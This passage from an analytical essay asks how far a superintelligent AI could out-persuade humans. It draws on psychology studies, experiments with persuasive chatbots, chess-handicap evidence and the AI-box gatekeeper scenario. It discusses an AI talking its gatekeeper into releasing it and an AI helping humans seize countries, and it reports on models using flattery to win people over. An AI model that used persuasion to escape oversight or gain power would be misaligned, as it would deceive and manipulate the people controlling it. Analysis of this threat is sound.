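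Hinton doesn't treat his question as proof either. In the Nobel interview, he called people who are sure everything will be fine "crazy", and said the same of people who are sure AI will take over.

### Why being persuadable feels like a weakness

Hinton imagines a company whose chief executive is very dumb, probably the son of the last one, and has a very smart assistant. The son makes suggestions, the assistant makes everything work, and the son feels great without realising that he isn't really in control. If you asked him whether anyone ever talks him into things, he would sincerely say no.

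*Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, a forum post, blames "hubris and denial" for people's trouble in taking the idea seriously. Someone who loses at one thing tells himself he is still the best at something else. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* recounts Hinton's grander version, in which Copernicus told people they weren't at the centre of the universe, Darwin told them they were animals, and AI will be the third great humbling, showing them they aren't the cleverest.

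Sigmund Freud drew up the same list a century ago and put his own work third. He saw it as a blow to human vanity because it claimed that people are not masters of their own minds. This is closer to the dispute about persuasion than Hinton's version is. Most chess players have long accepted losing to a computer, but being talked into something is more embarrassing. It suggests that you were gullible, and people make an effort to avoid thinking that of themselves.

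In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the best-known form of this bias the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that persuasion sways others more than it sways them. He began with a story from the Second World War. Japanese planes dropped leaflets on an American unit of black soldiers with white officers, urging the soldiers not to risk their lives in a white man's war. There was no sign that the leaflets influenced the soldiers, but the army withdrew the unit the next day, apparently because somebody in command assumed the leaflets would work. Davison supported the idea with four small, informal experiments, and a large literature followed. Bryant Paul and colleagues pooled 32 studies in 2000 and found an average correlation of 0.50 between whom people were judging (themselves or others) and how much influence they saw, which is large for social psychology. Ye Sun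 and colleagues pooled more studies in 2008 and found a smaller gap, of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation.

In 2001, for example, Michael Steinman and colleagues surveyed 105 trainee doctors about gifts and other promotions from drug companies. 61% said the promotions didn't influence what they prescribed, but only 16% believed other doctors were equally unaffected. These answers are hard to reconcile, because if the 61% were right about themselves, most of the group was immune and hardly any of them had noticed it in their colleagues.

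Any one of the 61% could have been right about themselves, since half of all people are less persuadable than the median person. The survey shows that many of the doctors were mistaken about somebody, but not whether they overrated the drug companies' influence on their colleagues or underrated it on themselves.

Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, tried to separate those two errors by comparing people's estimates of how far persuasive material had moved them and others with how far it really did move people. The participants were about right about other people but underestimated how much their own views had changed. Anyone who argues from a sense of immunity is therefore relying on the kind of judgement that these participants got wrong.

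This seems to be partly because people judge themselves and others on different evidence. They judge others by what they do and by general theories about what sways people, but they judge themselves by looking inward, where they usually can't see a bias. A doctor who prescribes the drug whose logo is on her pen remembers, probably correctly, that she was thinking about the patient. People also give their own intentions a lot of credit. An article in The Psychologist says that everyone knows the smell of fresh cookies breaks people's willpower, but that we consider ourselves free agents "generally immune" to such things.

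Telling people about a bias does little to help them see it in themselves. Emily Pronin and colleagues showed this in 2002 with the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above their peers on desirable traits. They had students rate themselves, explained the effect, and asked whether it had influenced their ratings. Of those who had shown the effect, 63% said their ratings were accurate, and another 13% thought they had been too modest.

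Showing people that they can be fooled works better than telling them. Brad Sagarin and colleagues (2002) taught students to distinguish advertisements with real experts from those with fake ones, such as an actor dressed as an expert. The lesson made the students more resistant to the fake experts, and it helped most when the researchers first showed them that they had just fallen for one. Until then, the students had apparently seen the lesson as useful mainly for other people.

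These studies are limited evidence for two reasons. First, people answering a questionnaire may be protecting their reputations as well as their self-esteem, and a doctor who privately suspects that the free lunches influence prescribing may not want to write it down. Second, the stakes are small. A pen can nudge a doctor towards one of two similar pills, but the same doctor might be impossible to talk into harming a patient. People who are wrong about small influences are more likely to be wrong about large ones, but this doesn't show that the large ones exist.

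### Felt immunity to AI

In *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, Chen and Chiu (2026) showed 497 people in Taiwan false health messages of the kind that circulate on the messaging app LINE, such as the claim that lemon water prevents 90% of cancers. Some were written by an AI and some by humans. Participants could tell which were which 53.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet the more they thought they knew about AI, and the more confident they were in their ability to check information, the more vulnerable they thought other people were compared with themselves. Some of the confident participants may really have been better at telling the messages apart, but the group as a whole showed little skill.

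The gap shrank when people found the messages hard to judge, which is encouraging because it means difficulty makes people humbler. But this effect may not help much against a good persuader, whose messages would presumably be easy to follow and feel easy to judge.

Some people do admit that AI could sway them. Fu and Li (2026) collected 726 questionnaires for *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* and found that people recognise that AI-generated misinformation easily influences them too. Participants in *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, which covers three countries, also admitted they were susceptible, although they thought others were more vulnerable. Even Elon Musk, who is not known for modesty, counts himself among the possible victims. Pride therefore can't fully explain why many people say AI could not out-argue them.

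How people describe themselves matters less than whether the description predicts what happens to them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) has data on this. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model by text, for up to five minutes each. The model had instructions to argue for a particular answer, which might be right or wrong. In three of the four experiments, participants afterwards filled in a standard questionnaire about traits that go with being easily persuaded.

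The questionnaire did a poor job of picking out those who changed their answers, which suggests that people are poor judges of how persuadable they are. A difference of one standard deviation on the scale went with a difference of 3.9 percentage points in the model's chance of success. The models won 71% of the disagreements in which they didn't back down, so someone clearly tougher than average by their own account might bring that down to about 67%. Most of this weak link came from the items about enjoying hard thinking. Expertise in the subject didn't protect people either.

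Confidence in a particular answer did help people resist persuasion, but mostly when the answer was right. The researchers estimated that a model would persuade 82% of people who were right and 50% sure, and 60% of people who were right and 90% sure. For people who were wrong, the figures were 83% and 77%. Even in the most resistant of these groups, most people would be persuaded. Nor can people use this pattern to judge their own safety, because being 90% sure and right feels the same as being 90% sure and wrong. Still, the questions were brain-teasers, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth of the same size, and few people care about the answers as much as a resolute gatekeeper cares about keeping a box shut.

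People sometimes don't seem to notice that they are being influenced. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants talked to both a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements and a neutral one. They rated the two about equally convincing, and the paper concludes that they weren't aware of the influence. That is plausible, but the ratings measure awareness only indirectly.

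In other cases people notice that they are being influenced and change their minds anyway, so noticing evidently doesn't make them immune. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. For half the participants, the AI fitted its arguments to information about their values and circumstances. This raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%. These participants reported feeling more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as any more correct or trustworthy. People who began further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it while thinking less of its advice. They also had further to move, which may explain some of the larger shift.

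Warnings have had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with a total of 3,208 participants. Some first read a short notice that language models can sound confident without being accurate and that someone may have instructed the models to persuade or manipulate, which helped them resist persuasion. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but didn't reduce its effect on them.

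A likely reason for the difference is that the political chatbots mostly argued against what people already believed, whereas the other chatbot told them that they had been in the right. A warning gives people a reason to resist, and they may use it more readily against an unwelcome message than against a compliment. Consistent with this, Jones and colleagues found that, of the persuasive moves they looked for in the models' opening messages, only flattery predicted success, with about two and a half times the odds of winning the person over. They caution that only a randomised test could show that the flattery was the cause. If it was, then pride is itself a weakness, as well as something that hides people's weaknesses from them.

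Training can also make people harder to persuade, apparently without their being able to tell why. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model going through its training. Afterwards, persuasive AI had less effect on them and they rated their own knowledge of AI more highly, but the higher ratings didn't account for the increased resistance.

### Explaining a belief away

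The confident "no" could be true even if it comes from vanity and from never having dealt with a cleverer species. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of where it came from the genetic fallacy, and Hinton's life illustrates the mistake. His atheist parents sent him to a Christian school at the age of seven, where, as he tells it in the Nobel interview, everybody else believed obvious nonsense and he turned out to be right. He then spent decades on neural networks while most of his field thought them hopeless, and turned out to be right again. A critic could attribute his warnings about AI to a lifelong taste for being right when everyone else is wrong. The critic might have a point, but it would not be evidence about AI.

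The origin of a belief matters when the belief is used as evidence. Someone who says "I just know it couldn't happen to me" is offering a feeling as a reason, so it is fair to ask how often people feel that way and are wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of people are immune to a certain persuader, that 90% of them feel immune, and that 60% of everyone else does too. Then 66% of the population feel immune, made up of 18% who are and 48% who aren't. Someone who feels immune therefore has about a 27% chance of being immune, up from 20% before the feeling was taken into account. That is some evidence, but weak grounds for trusting the person to keep a dangerous AI in its box.

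People who accuse others of pride tend to forget that feeling immune to persuasion doesn't make someone less likely to be immune. The feeling would be a bad sign only if it were more common among vulnerable people than among immune ones. That could happen if it made people careless, as Sagarin's students perhaps were. But in Jones and colleagues' data, people who described themselves as harder to persuade were slightly harder to persuade. The two gatekeepers who gave Tuxedage almost no chance of winning also kept their boxes shut.

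The same kind of explanation works just as well for the fear of AI. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* attributes the fear of an AI takeover to human evolution. It argues that because intelligence was a key to social dominance among our primate ancestors, people assume an intelligent machine would want to dominate, though those who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us". Even if this argument about what machines would want is entirely correct, it leaves open how persuasive they could be. An ambitious person could still use a machine with no ambitions of its own to persuade others.

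One can easily make up a similar explanation for the belief that a superintelligent system could out-argue anyone. Many of the people who worry about superintelligence are clever, owe their success to it, and spend their time with others who admire cleverness. They have an obvious motive to believe that enough of it could do anything, including persuade people to release a system from any confinement. People who run AI companies also have a financial motive. If vanity about human intelligence explains the confident "no", vanity about intelligence in general explains the confident "yes" equally well, so neither explanation helps settle whether such a system could out-argue people.

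Feeling immune to persuasion is weak evidence of being immune. A doctor who wants to know whether drug companies' free lunches affect her would learn more by comparing her prescriptions with those of a colleague who never goes. But a general reason for thinking that a more intelligent system could not out-argue ordinary people doesn't depend on anyone feeling immune. Bryan Caplan's claim that words don't work that way is about words, so his vanity or modesty has no bearing on whether it is right.

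## How much better than the best human persuaders anything could be

Caplan's claim that words don't work that way suggests that persuasion may be a task at which nothing could be much better than people already are. A task's headroom is how much better than the best humans anything could be at it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two ways for a task to have little headroom. It can be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would be bad at it, which the paper calls a "low ceiling".

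Even the best human persuaders often fail. If nothing could do much better, many attempts at persuasion must fail no matter who makes them. That would count against the middle version of the claim, which needs a persuader far better than any human, but not against the weak version, which only needs one that is somewhat better at some tasks.

### What evolution has already done

In 2010 Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that humans have evolved "epistemic vigilance", a set of abilities for deciding whether to believe what others tell them. They reasoned that communication has to benefit both sides to last, because if listeners usually lost out by listening, they would have evolved to stop. So people check whether the speaker is knowledgeable and means them well, and whether the message fits with what they already know. Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, went further in his book *Not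 Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are hard to influence and that most propaganda and advertising achieves little. There is good evidence for this in politics. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

Evolution has presumably made people better at persuading, too. A commenter on the forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that the ability to persuade has long affected how many children people have, which is hardly true of mathematical ability. He therefore expects machines to overtake humans at mathematics long before they overtake them at persuasion.

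The usual reason for doubting that anything could far outdo the best human persuaders is that humans evolved to persuade and resist other humans. But a human persuader has one lifetime, spends little of it persuading, and can give each listener only so much attention. Matthew Gray's calculation about doctors, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, shows how much more experience a machine could have. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has had 100,000 visits. The UK's health service handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so a system that learned from a year of its records would have roughly 50,000 years of experience. A system that learned from millions of conversations might have a similar advantage over a salesman. But chat logs rarely show whether anyone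 changed their mind for good, while medical records often show who recovered.

A machine's reply may also give a misleading impression of goodwill. A stranger who writes you a thoughtful 600-word reply has gone to some trouble, which is a reason to think they mean well. A machine can write 600 words with almost no effort, but its reply may feel just as considerate.

Humans may also be far from the best possible persuaders, despite their long evolution. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who thinks fears of superintelligence are silly, points out in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) that anyone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can. Evolution had no direct way to produce motorcycles, and it may likewise have had no way to produce some kinds of persuader.

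The comparison leaves out the listener, though, because people evolved to resist persuaders and nothing evolved to slow motorcycles down. Some of people's defences are crude enough to work on persuaders nobody has met before. For example, people can distrust a stranger who wants something from them without understanding the stranger's trick. So I think evolution gives us good reason to expect stubborn listeners, but much weaker reason to believe that humans have already found every way of persuading them.

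Even if vigilance works exactly as Sperber and Mercier describe, people can still be deceived by a source they have come to trust after a year of excellent advice. Swindlers build this kind of trust by paying early investors handsomely.

### Stephen Hawking's cat

Cegłowski's best-known argument is that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, couldn't have got an unwilling cat into its carrier. Hawking could have modelled the cat's behaviour and thought of ways to persuade it, but Cegłowski says he would have failed even if he had spent his career studying feline motivation instead of physics. He expects the objection that Hawking was disabled, and answers that an AI would also begin without a body and would have to talk people into things. Even Einstein, who was able-bodied, would have had to resort to force, and his intelligence wouldn't have helped much with that. The example is still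 popular, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated it this June.

Gray replies that Hawking could have hired someone to do it. He adds that you don't need force if you have time for operant conditioning, which means rewarding an animal for each step towards what you want. Lydia Pratsch and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had used food rewards to train eleven cats to use a carrier over six weeks, and that these cats were calmer on a car journey than untrained ones.

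Someone who could only talk to the cat couldn't offer it food. But humans can get some animals to do things with sound alone, even things that are very bad for them. A hunter with a duck call imitates the noises of contented ducks, and wild ducks fly down within range of his gun. Slaughterhouses have used a trained "Judas goat" to lead sheep to their deaths without anyone pushing them.

These tricks work because ducks already go where other ducks seem to be feeding, and sheep already follow a leader. Humans were clever enough to notice these responses, but didn't create them. A hunter's call can't make a duck do something it has no tendency to do, though a duck that answers the call may end up killed and eaten. A superintelligence might be in a similar position with humans. It would be very good at finding whatever already moves people, but would have trouble where there was no existing response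 to use.

Humans respond to many more things than ducks do. As Gray points out, people often act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, which makes it easier to persuade a person than a cat through speech or text. You can promise a person money next year, or frighten them with something happening in another country. But people can also warn each other by explaining how a trick works, which ducks can't do with a duck call. In one morning, a newspaper can explain a fraud to a million readers.

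Cegłowski's third example has little to do with persuasion, because it is about killing emus. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were ruining crops, and the birds scattered and mostly got away. Gray thinks repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, as they did when people moved from clubbing rats to using traps and poison. The emus fit this too, since the government later offered bounties and hunters claimed 57,034 in six months of 1934.

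### Leaders and their circumstances

We could learn something about the upper limit of persuasion from the most persuasive people in history if we knew how much of their success was due to skill. Doubters think it was mostly due to circumstances, such as the illness of the Tsar's son in Rasputin's case. Steve Jobs supposedly had a "reality distortion field", but it mostly helped him sell computers and phones that people wanted very much.

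Hitler, whom people regard as one of the most powerful orators ever, is the most important case. His party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, 18.3% in 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. His skill as a speaker can't have grown that much in four years, but Germany had fallen into the Depression. In 2018 Peter Selb and Simon Munzert compared election results in places where Hitler had and hadn't spoken, using hundreds of his appearances between 1927 and 1933. Surprisingly, the speeches made almost no difference, except in the short and one-sided campaign before the presidential run-off of 1932. This method would miss any influence that newspapers carried to places he didn't visit, and it doesn't measure how persuasive he was in a small room.

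The blogger nostalgebraist used cults to argue that nothing could be much more persuasive than the best human persuaders. He could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but he doubted there could be a "super-Hubbard" who would win over people with no interest in joining cults.

Scott Alexander, another blogger, replied first that people who think a quantity can't go beyond the most extreme value yet seen should have to show why. Socrates might have thought it could never get much colder than an Athenian winter. We know where absolute zero is only because of careful experiments and a theory that explains why it is there. Alexander also replied that Hubbard is nowhere near the top of the human range. He ranked Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and ruled Germany within about fourteen years, above Hubbard. He ranked Muhammad, who began with his own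 family and had united Arabia by the time he died, above Hitler. Alexander, who stressed that he wasn't calling Muhammad manipulative, was worried about the level above him.

The first reply seems right to me. The best persuader so far shows how persuasive people have been, which is only indirect evidence of what is possible. But the reply only removes a reason for thinking that the ceiling is low. The second reply is weaker because it ranks people by how much they achieved rather than how persuasive they were. As *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* says, religions have grown mainly through births, conquest and adoption by rulers, since converting adults is very hard.

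A better test is whether the same person succeeds repeatedly in different circumstances, because luck shouldn't repeat. History has few clear examples. When Napoleon returned from exile in March 1815 with about a thousand men, the soldiers the king had sent to stop him joined him instead. But many of them had already served under him, so he was hardly starting again with strangers. The reliable differences between human persuaders appear in much smaller tasks.

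*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also argues that dictators didn't rise by luck alone, because they tend to have been openly ambitious long before they had any power, and such ambition is rare in the population. This doesn't follow, because ambition might only give someone a chance of getting lucky, as buying a ticket does in a lottery.

Even if circumstances matter more than skill, a machine could still do well by choosing whom to persuade and when. A human leader is limited to one country and one period of history, but a machine that talks to millions of people could look for the few who are lonely, frightened or newly bankrupt that week. It couldn't choose among people if it had to persuade a single gatekeeper, but it might be able to wait until he was more vulnerable.

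### Narrow channels and chaotic minds

Another argument for a low ceiling is that a persuader who communicates only by text can't learn enough about the listener to control them. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries about one bit of information per letter, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A gatekeeper who typed forty words a minute for two hours would produce 4,800 words, which carry roughly 29,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody, however intelligent, could work out its state from four kilobytes.

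A persuader may need to know only a little about a listener. Thirty-three well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one person from everyone alive, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. Finding out what someone wants, what they fear and whom they trust might take an evening's conversation. People may also fall into only a hundred or so types as far as persuasion is concerned, in which case seven such answers would be enough to identify a listener's type. That would make a persuader's job easier, but a superintelligence would then gain little from studying each person more closely.

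Chaos is a deeper problem. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially, as they do in pinball. Suppose an error starts at size ε and is multiplied by k each day, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size Δ. The forecast then lasts for

T = log(Δ/ε) / log(k) days.

Heninger and Johnson think that some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable in principle, and that this could make it harder for a superintelligence to "hack" people and keep precise control of them for long. Their main example of chaos is the weather. After about ten days, forecasts become less accurate than historical averages, and better computers can push this limit back only slowly. If the error in a forecast doubles daily, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days. They say that single neurons and small networks of neurons can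 also behave chaotically, though nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

I think this is a serious objection to the strong version of the claim, which seems to require very accurate predictions of how each person will react. It is a much weaker objection to the middle version. Heninger and Johnson themselves say that one can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, at least a fairly simple one. A casino can't predict where the ball will land, but with 37 slots on the wheel and payouts set as if there were 36, it keeps about 2.7% of everything people stake. A persuader with a million listeners could rely on averages in the same way, but with only one listener it could easily fail even if the odds were in its favour.

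Controlling something can also be easier than predicting it. A pinball player can use the flippers to keep the ball in play without knowing its whole path in advance. Similarly, a persuader who talks to someone every day has many chances to adjust its approach, which is one reason to worry more about companions than about strangers.

Adam Elkus makes a less mathematical version of the argument in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis. He borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Clausewitz to describe everything that gets in the way of plans, and says its greatest source is other people. Vladimir Putin had a dictator's power when he invaded Ukraine, but his informants and spies told him what he wanted to hear. Drivers for Uber and Lyft worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. The whole American public health establishment couldn't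 get people to wear masks.

Elkus admits that none of this decisively refutes the doom scenarios, and masks are a worse example than he thinks, because a campaign can meet enormous friction and still change what most of a country does. In August 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 85% of American adults said they had worn a mask in shops all or most of the time during the past month. Rules and social pressure had a lot to do with that, and some of those people were surely exaggerating, but hardly any of them had worn one a year earlier.

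### Chess with a piece missing

Handicap chess shows how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. The stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or a queen, and the more they can give up and still break even, the greater the difference in skill. Doubters like the example because any chess program must lose if you take away enough of its pieces.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a forum post, describes one such experiment. Its author, a casual player with an estimated rating of about 1100, found that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, couldn't reliably beat him after giving up its queen. He concluded that intelligence "counts for a lot, but it ain't everything".

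Readers objected that Stockfish picks its moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. Without a queen, it is losing against best play whatever it does, so it has no reason to set a trap that a casual player would fall into. Lichess, a free chess site, explains this with rock-paper-scissors. If you choose at random, nobody can exploit you, but you also won't gain anything from an opponent who always plays rock. To exploit him you have to play paper, which leaves you open to scissors.

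Volunteers then adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to exploit human mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a network trained to play without one of its knights beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses in an unofficial match. The best earlier result by a program at that handicap and speed was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches.

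Stronger players and larger handicaps followed. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Restrepo's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025) reproduces Kaufman's account of four games against Jaan Ehlvest, who was once fifth in the world. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who came out ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded.

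The chess engine Leela played slow games in two events. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) announced an eight-game match in which Leela would play without a knight, and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) gives the score before the last game. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers 31 games that Leela played without a rook against strong amateurs and masters, whose ratings averaged 2166.

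| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Speed | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Fast | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Fast | 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Very fast | Drawn match |
| Queen | Ehlvest | Fast | 3–1 |
| Queen, for a knight | Xiong | Fast | 14–20 |
| Knight | Benjamin | Slow | 3–4, with one game to play |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem | Slow | 22–9 |

For decades, people assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine in a slow game. Kaufman now estimates that a player with an extra rook needs a rating of about 2400 to score evenly, the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. With an extra knight, the player needs about 2600. In all five human wins in Jerusalem, the player's accuracy score was at least 97%. Some players scored above 90% and still lost, because the chess engine Leela kept the position complicated until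 they made a serious mistake.

Time helps the humans a great deal. Kaufman found that Leela, playing without a rook, performed at a rating of about 2909 in fast games and 2321 in slow ones. Under the standard rating formula, a player 588 points weaker than his opponent can expect about 3% of the points. If argument is similar, a gatekeeper who can sleep on a decision is much safer than one who has to answer straight away.

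How far is argument like chess? Some readers of the Stockfish experiment thought chess told us nothing about real conflicts. Another thought real life offers so many more possible moves that a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive. Someone else replied that real life is also far more uncertain, so intelligence might help only on average over a very long time, and might not matter in any single contest. Both points seem reasonable, but they support opposite conclusions about how much a small advantage would matter.

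The biggest difference between chess and persuasion is that checkmate ends the game whether or not the loser accepts it, whereas a gatekeeper who has run out of replies can still keep the box shut. Chess programs also get a clear result after every game and can play any number of games. By December 2025, Leela's handicap versions had played more than a million online. To practice as much, a persuader would need a huge number of real listeners or a very good simulation of them, and it would often have to guess whether it had persuaded them.

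So I don't think we can infer from chess how much headroom there is in persuasion. But chess does show that people can badly underestimate headroom, even in a game they have studied for centuries, and that general strength is different from skill against a particular kind of opponent. Stockfish could beat any human in an ordinary game, but it wasn't much good at playing a queen down, because nobody had built it to exploit human weaknesses. A superintelligence might likewise be a disappointing persuader at first, but it could study people and get better.

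### Slightly superhuman may be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that AI persuasion would be dangerous even if no persuader could ever be more than a little better than the best humans. The author was replying to a friend who thought that power is like an efficient market, in which people notice any new trick and adapt to it. The author answered that humans have taken over countries, so an AI could take one over by helping a human do it. If luck plays a large part, the AI could back many ambitious people at once and then concentrate on those who were making progress.

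This is a reasonable argument, but if a system backed a hundred would-be dictators, their chances of success wouldn't be independent. They would compete for the same few jobs, and in a stable country they might all fail for the same reason. Rivals would probably have AI systems too. One reader suggested that if everyone could be equally persuasive, power might be spread more evenly than it is now. That depends on whether everyone has about equally good systems, and on whether defending against persuasion is as easy as persuading.

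A persuader could do great harm without taking over a country. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of his voters there, about one Florida voter in 22,000, had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won. A persuader who failed with almost everyone could therefore have changed who governed the United States.

A persuader can need even fewer followers to kill people. Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had perhaps 10,000 followers in Japan, a country of about 125 million. Most people who heard of him thought he was ridiculous. But his followers included a few trained chemists, who made the nerve gas sarin for him, and in March 1995 other members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

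## Whether a listener can simply refuse

Most people who heard of Asahara turned him down without studying his teachings. Many doubters expect to do the same with a superintelligence, saying something like "I would just say no, whatever it said". Refusing could work even if persuasive words exist and the superintelligence finds them. It only requires that people can decide in advance how to respond to what they hear, and then stick to that decision.

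The reply can mean three policies, though: not listening at all, listening but never acting on what you hear, and listening with an open mind while rejecting whatever seems wrong. All three appear in the *Odyssey*. Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax. He wants to hear the song, so he has the crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he asks for release. Earlier sailors who listened with nothing to hold them back died on the Sirens' island.

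### What each policy protects and costs

Refusing to listen works against lies, flattery and sound arguments alike, so you don't have to tell them apart. Most people already deal this way with strangers who want something, which probably helps to explain why Tadepalli found so little sign of AI persuasion outside studies. But someone who never listens to a source will also miss its warnings and cures. Refusing also protects only the person who does it. If a persuader convinces your doctor, your boss and half your friends, it can influence you through them. And a gatekeeper whose job is to question the machine can't use this policy at all.

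The gatekeepers in the role-played games resolved to listen to the AI but never let it out. A persuader can try to change that resolution, as it can any other thought. The AI might tell a gatekeeper, "Your rule was sensible when you made it, but you didn't know then that another laboratory will open its box tomorrow." Odysseus's resolve failed as soon as he heard the Sirens' song, and he signalled to his crew to untie him. The rope saved him, along with a crew who couldn't hear the song. A colleague who holds a second key and never talks to the AI could give a gatekeeper similar protection.

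However, a rule to keep the box shut whatever the AI says would make the gatekeeper unnecessary, because the laboratory could seal the box permanently instead. It presumably employs him to judge whether the AI is safe to release, and the AI can try to influence that judgement. The rule also governs only his actions, so the AI could still change his beliefs. He might keep the box shut but campaign in his free time to change the rules.

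Listening with an open mind lets people benefit from good advice, but it protects them only as far as they can tell good advice from bad. Still, some participants in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) stayed close to their first opinions even after hearing AI arguments repeatedly.

It isn't clear that these people held out by thinking harder. In that study, the more susceptible participants tended to trust language models more, but also to enjoy effortful thinking more. By contrast, Jones and colleagues found that participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

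### Giving up on arguments

Scott Alexander defends a form of refusal in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, later reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex). In psychology, "learned helplessness" means that an animal stops trying to escape something unpleasant after repeatedly failing to. Alexander applies the term to people who have stopped trying to judge arguments. A friend had complained that most people lack the basic skill of believing a valid argument even when they dislike its conclusion. Alexander agreed at first, but concluded a few hours later that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea.

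His reason came from reading pseudohistory as a young man. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rearranges ancient history, seemed so obviously correct to him that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again, and so on for several more rounds.

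He stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Several were almost as gifted, and each had seemingly insurmountable evidence for a theory that contradicted the others. Noah's Flood, for example, couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since most of these arguments had to be wrong and all of them convinced him, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. If someone now argues that the Early Bronze Age was nothing like what historians think, he will agree that the argument makes complete sense and then "totally refuse" to change his mind.

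Alexander thinks most people should refuse to be persuaded by arguments most of the time, because politicians, crooked businessmen and smooth-talking lovers could otherwise argue them into anything. He suggests that clever people are more vulnerable in one respect. Many terrorists have been engineers, and he guesses that a bright engineer may never have met an argument he couldn't handle. Such an engineer hears a good argument for terrorism and concludes that he should become a terrorist, while a more experienced person would shrug and say that you can prove anything with arguments. This is speculation, and Alexander himself mentions a rival explanation, that engineering trains people to see the world in black and white.

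Alexander applies this policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and still trusts his own reason in most cases. He also takes advice from archaeologists, but doesn't choose them for how convincing they sound. This works against Velikovsky, who didn't convince the archaeologists, but it would help much less against a persuader who could out-argue them too.

### What it tells you that you are convinced

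Alexander calls his refusal "the correct Bayesian action", because if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, the fact that an argument is convincing is no evidence that it is true. How close false arguments come to sounding as convincing as true ones depends on the persuader, and researchers can measure it.

In the last of Jones and colleagues' experiments, either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5 argued against a fifth and final answer that the listener was about 90% sure of. The persuader argued for the truth half the time. Human persuaders won 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while GPT-5 won 78% and 63% of the time. So a listener who gave way to a human had a 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.33), or 66%, chance of having moved to the right answer. For a listener who gave way to GPT-5, the chance was 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.63), or only 55%.

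The experiment was too small to establish that the truth matters less when an AI is arguing. But as any persuader gets better at arguing for falsehoods, being convinced by it becomes weaker evidence that it is right. One that convinced everybody of everything would give its listeners no information about whether it was right, since they would be equally convinced either way.

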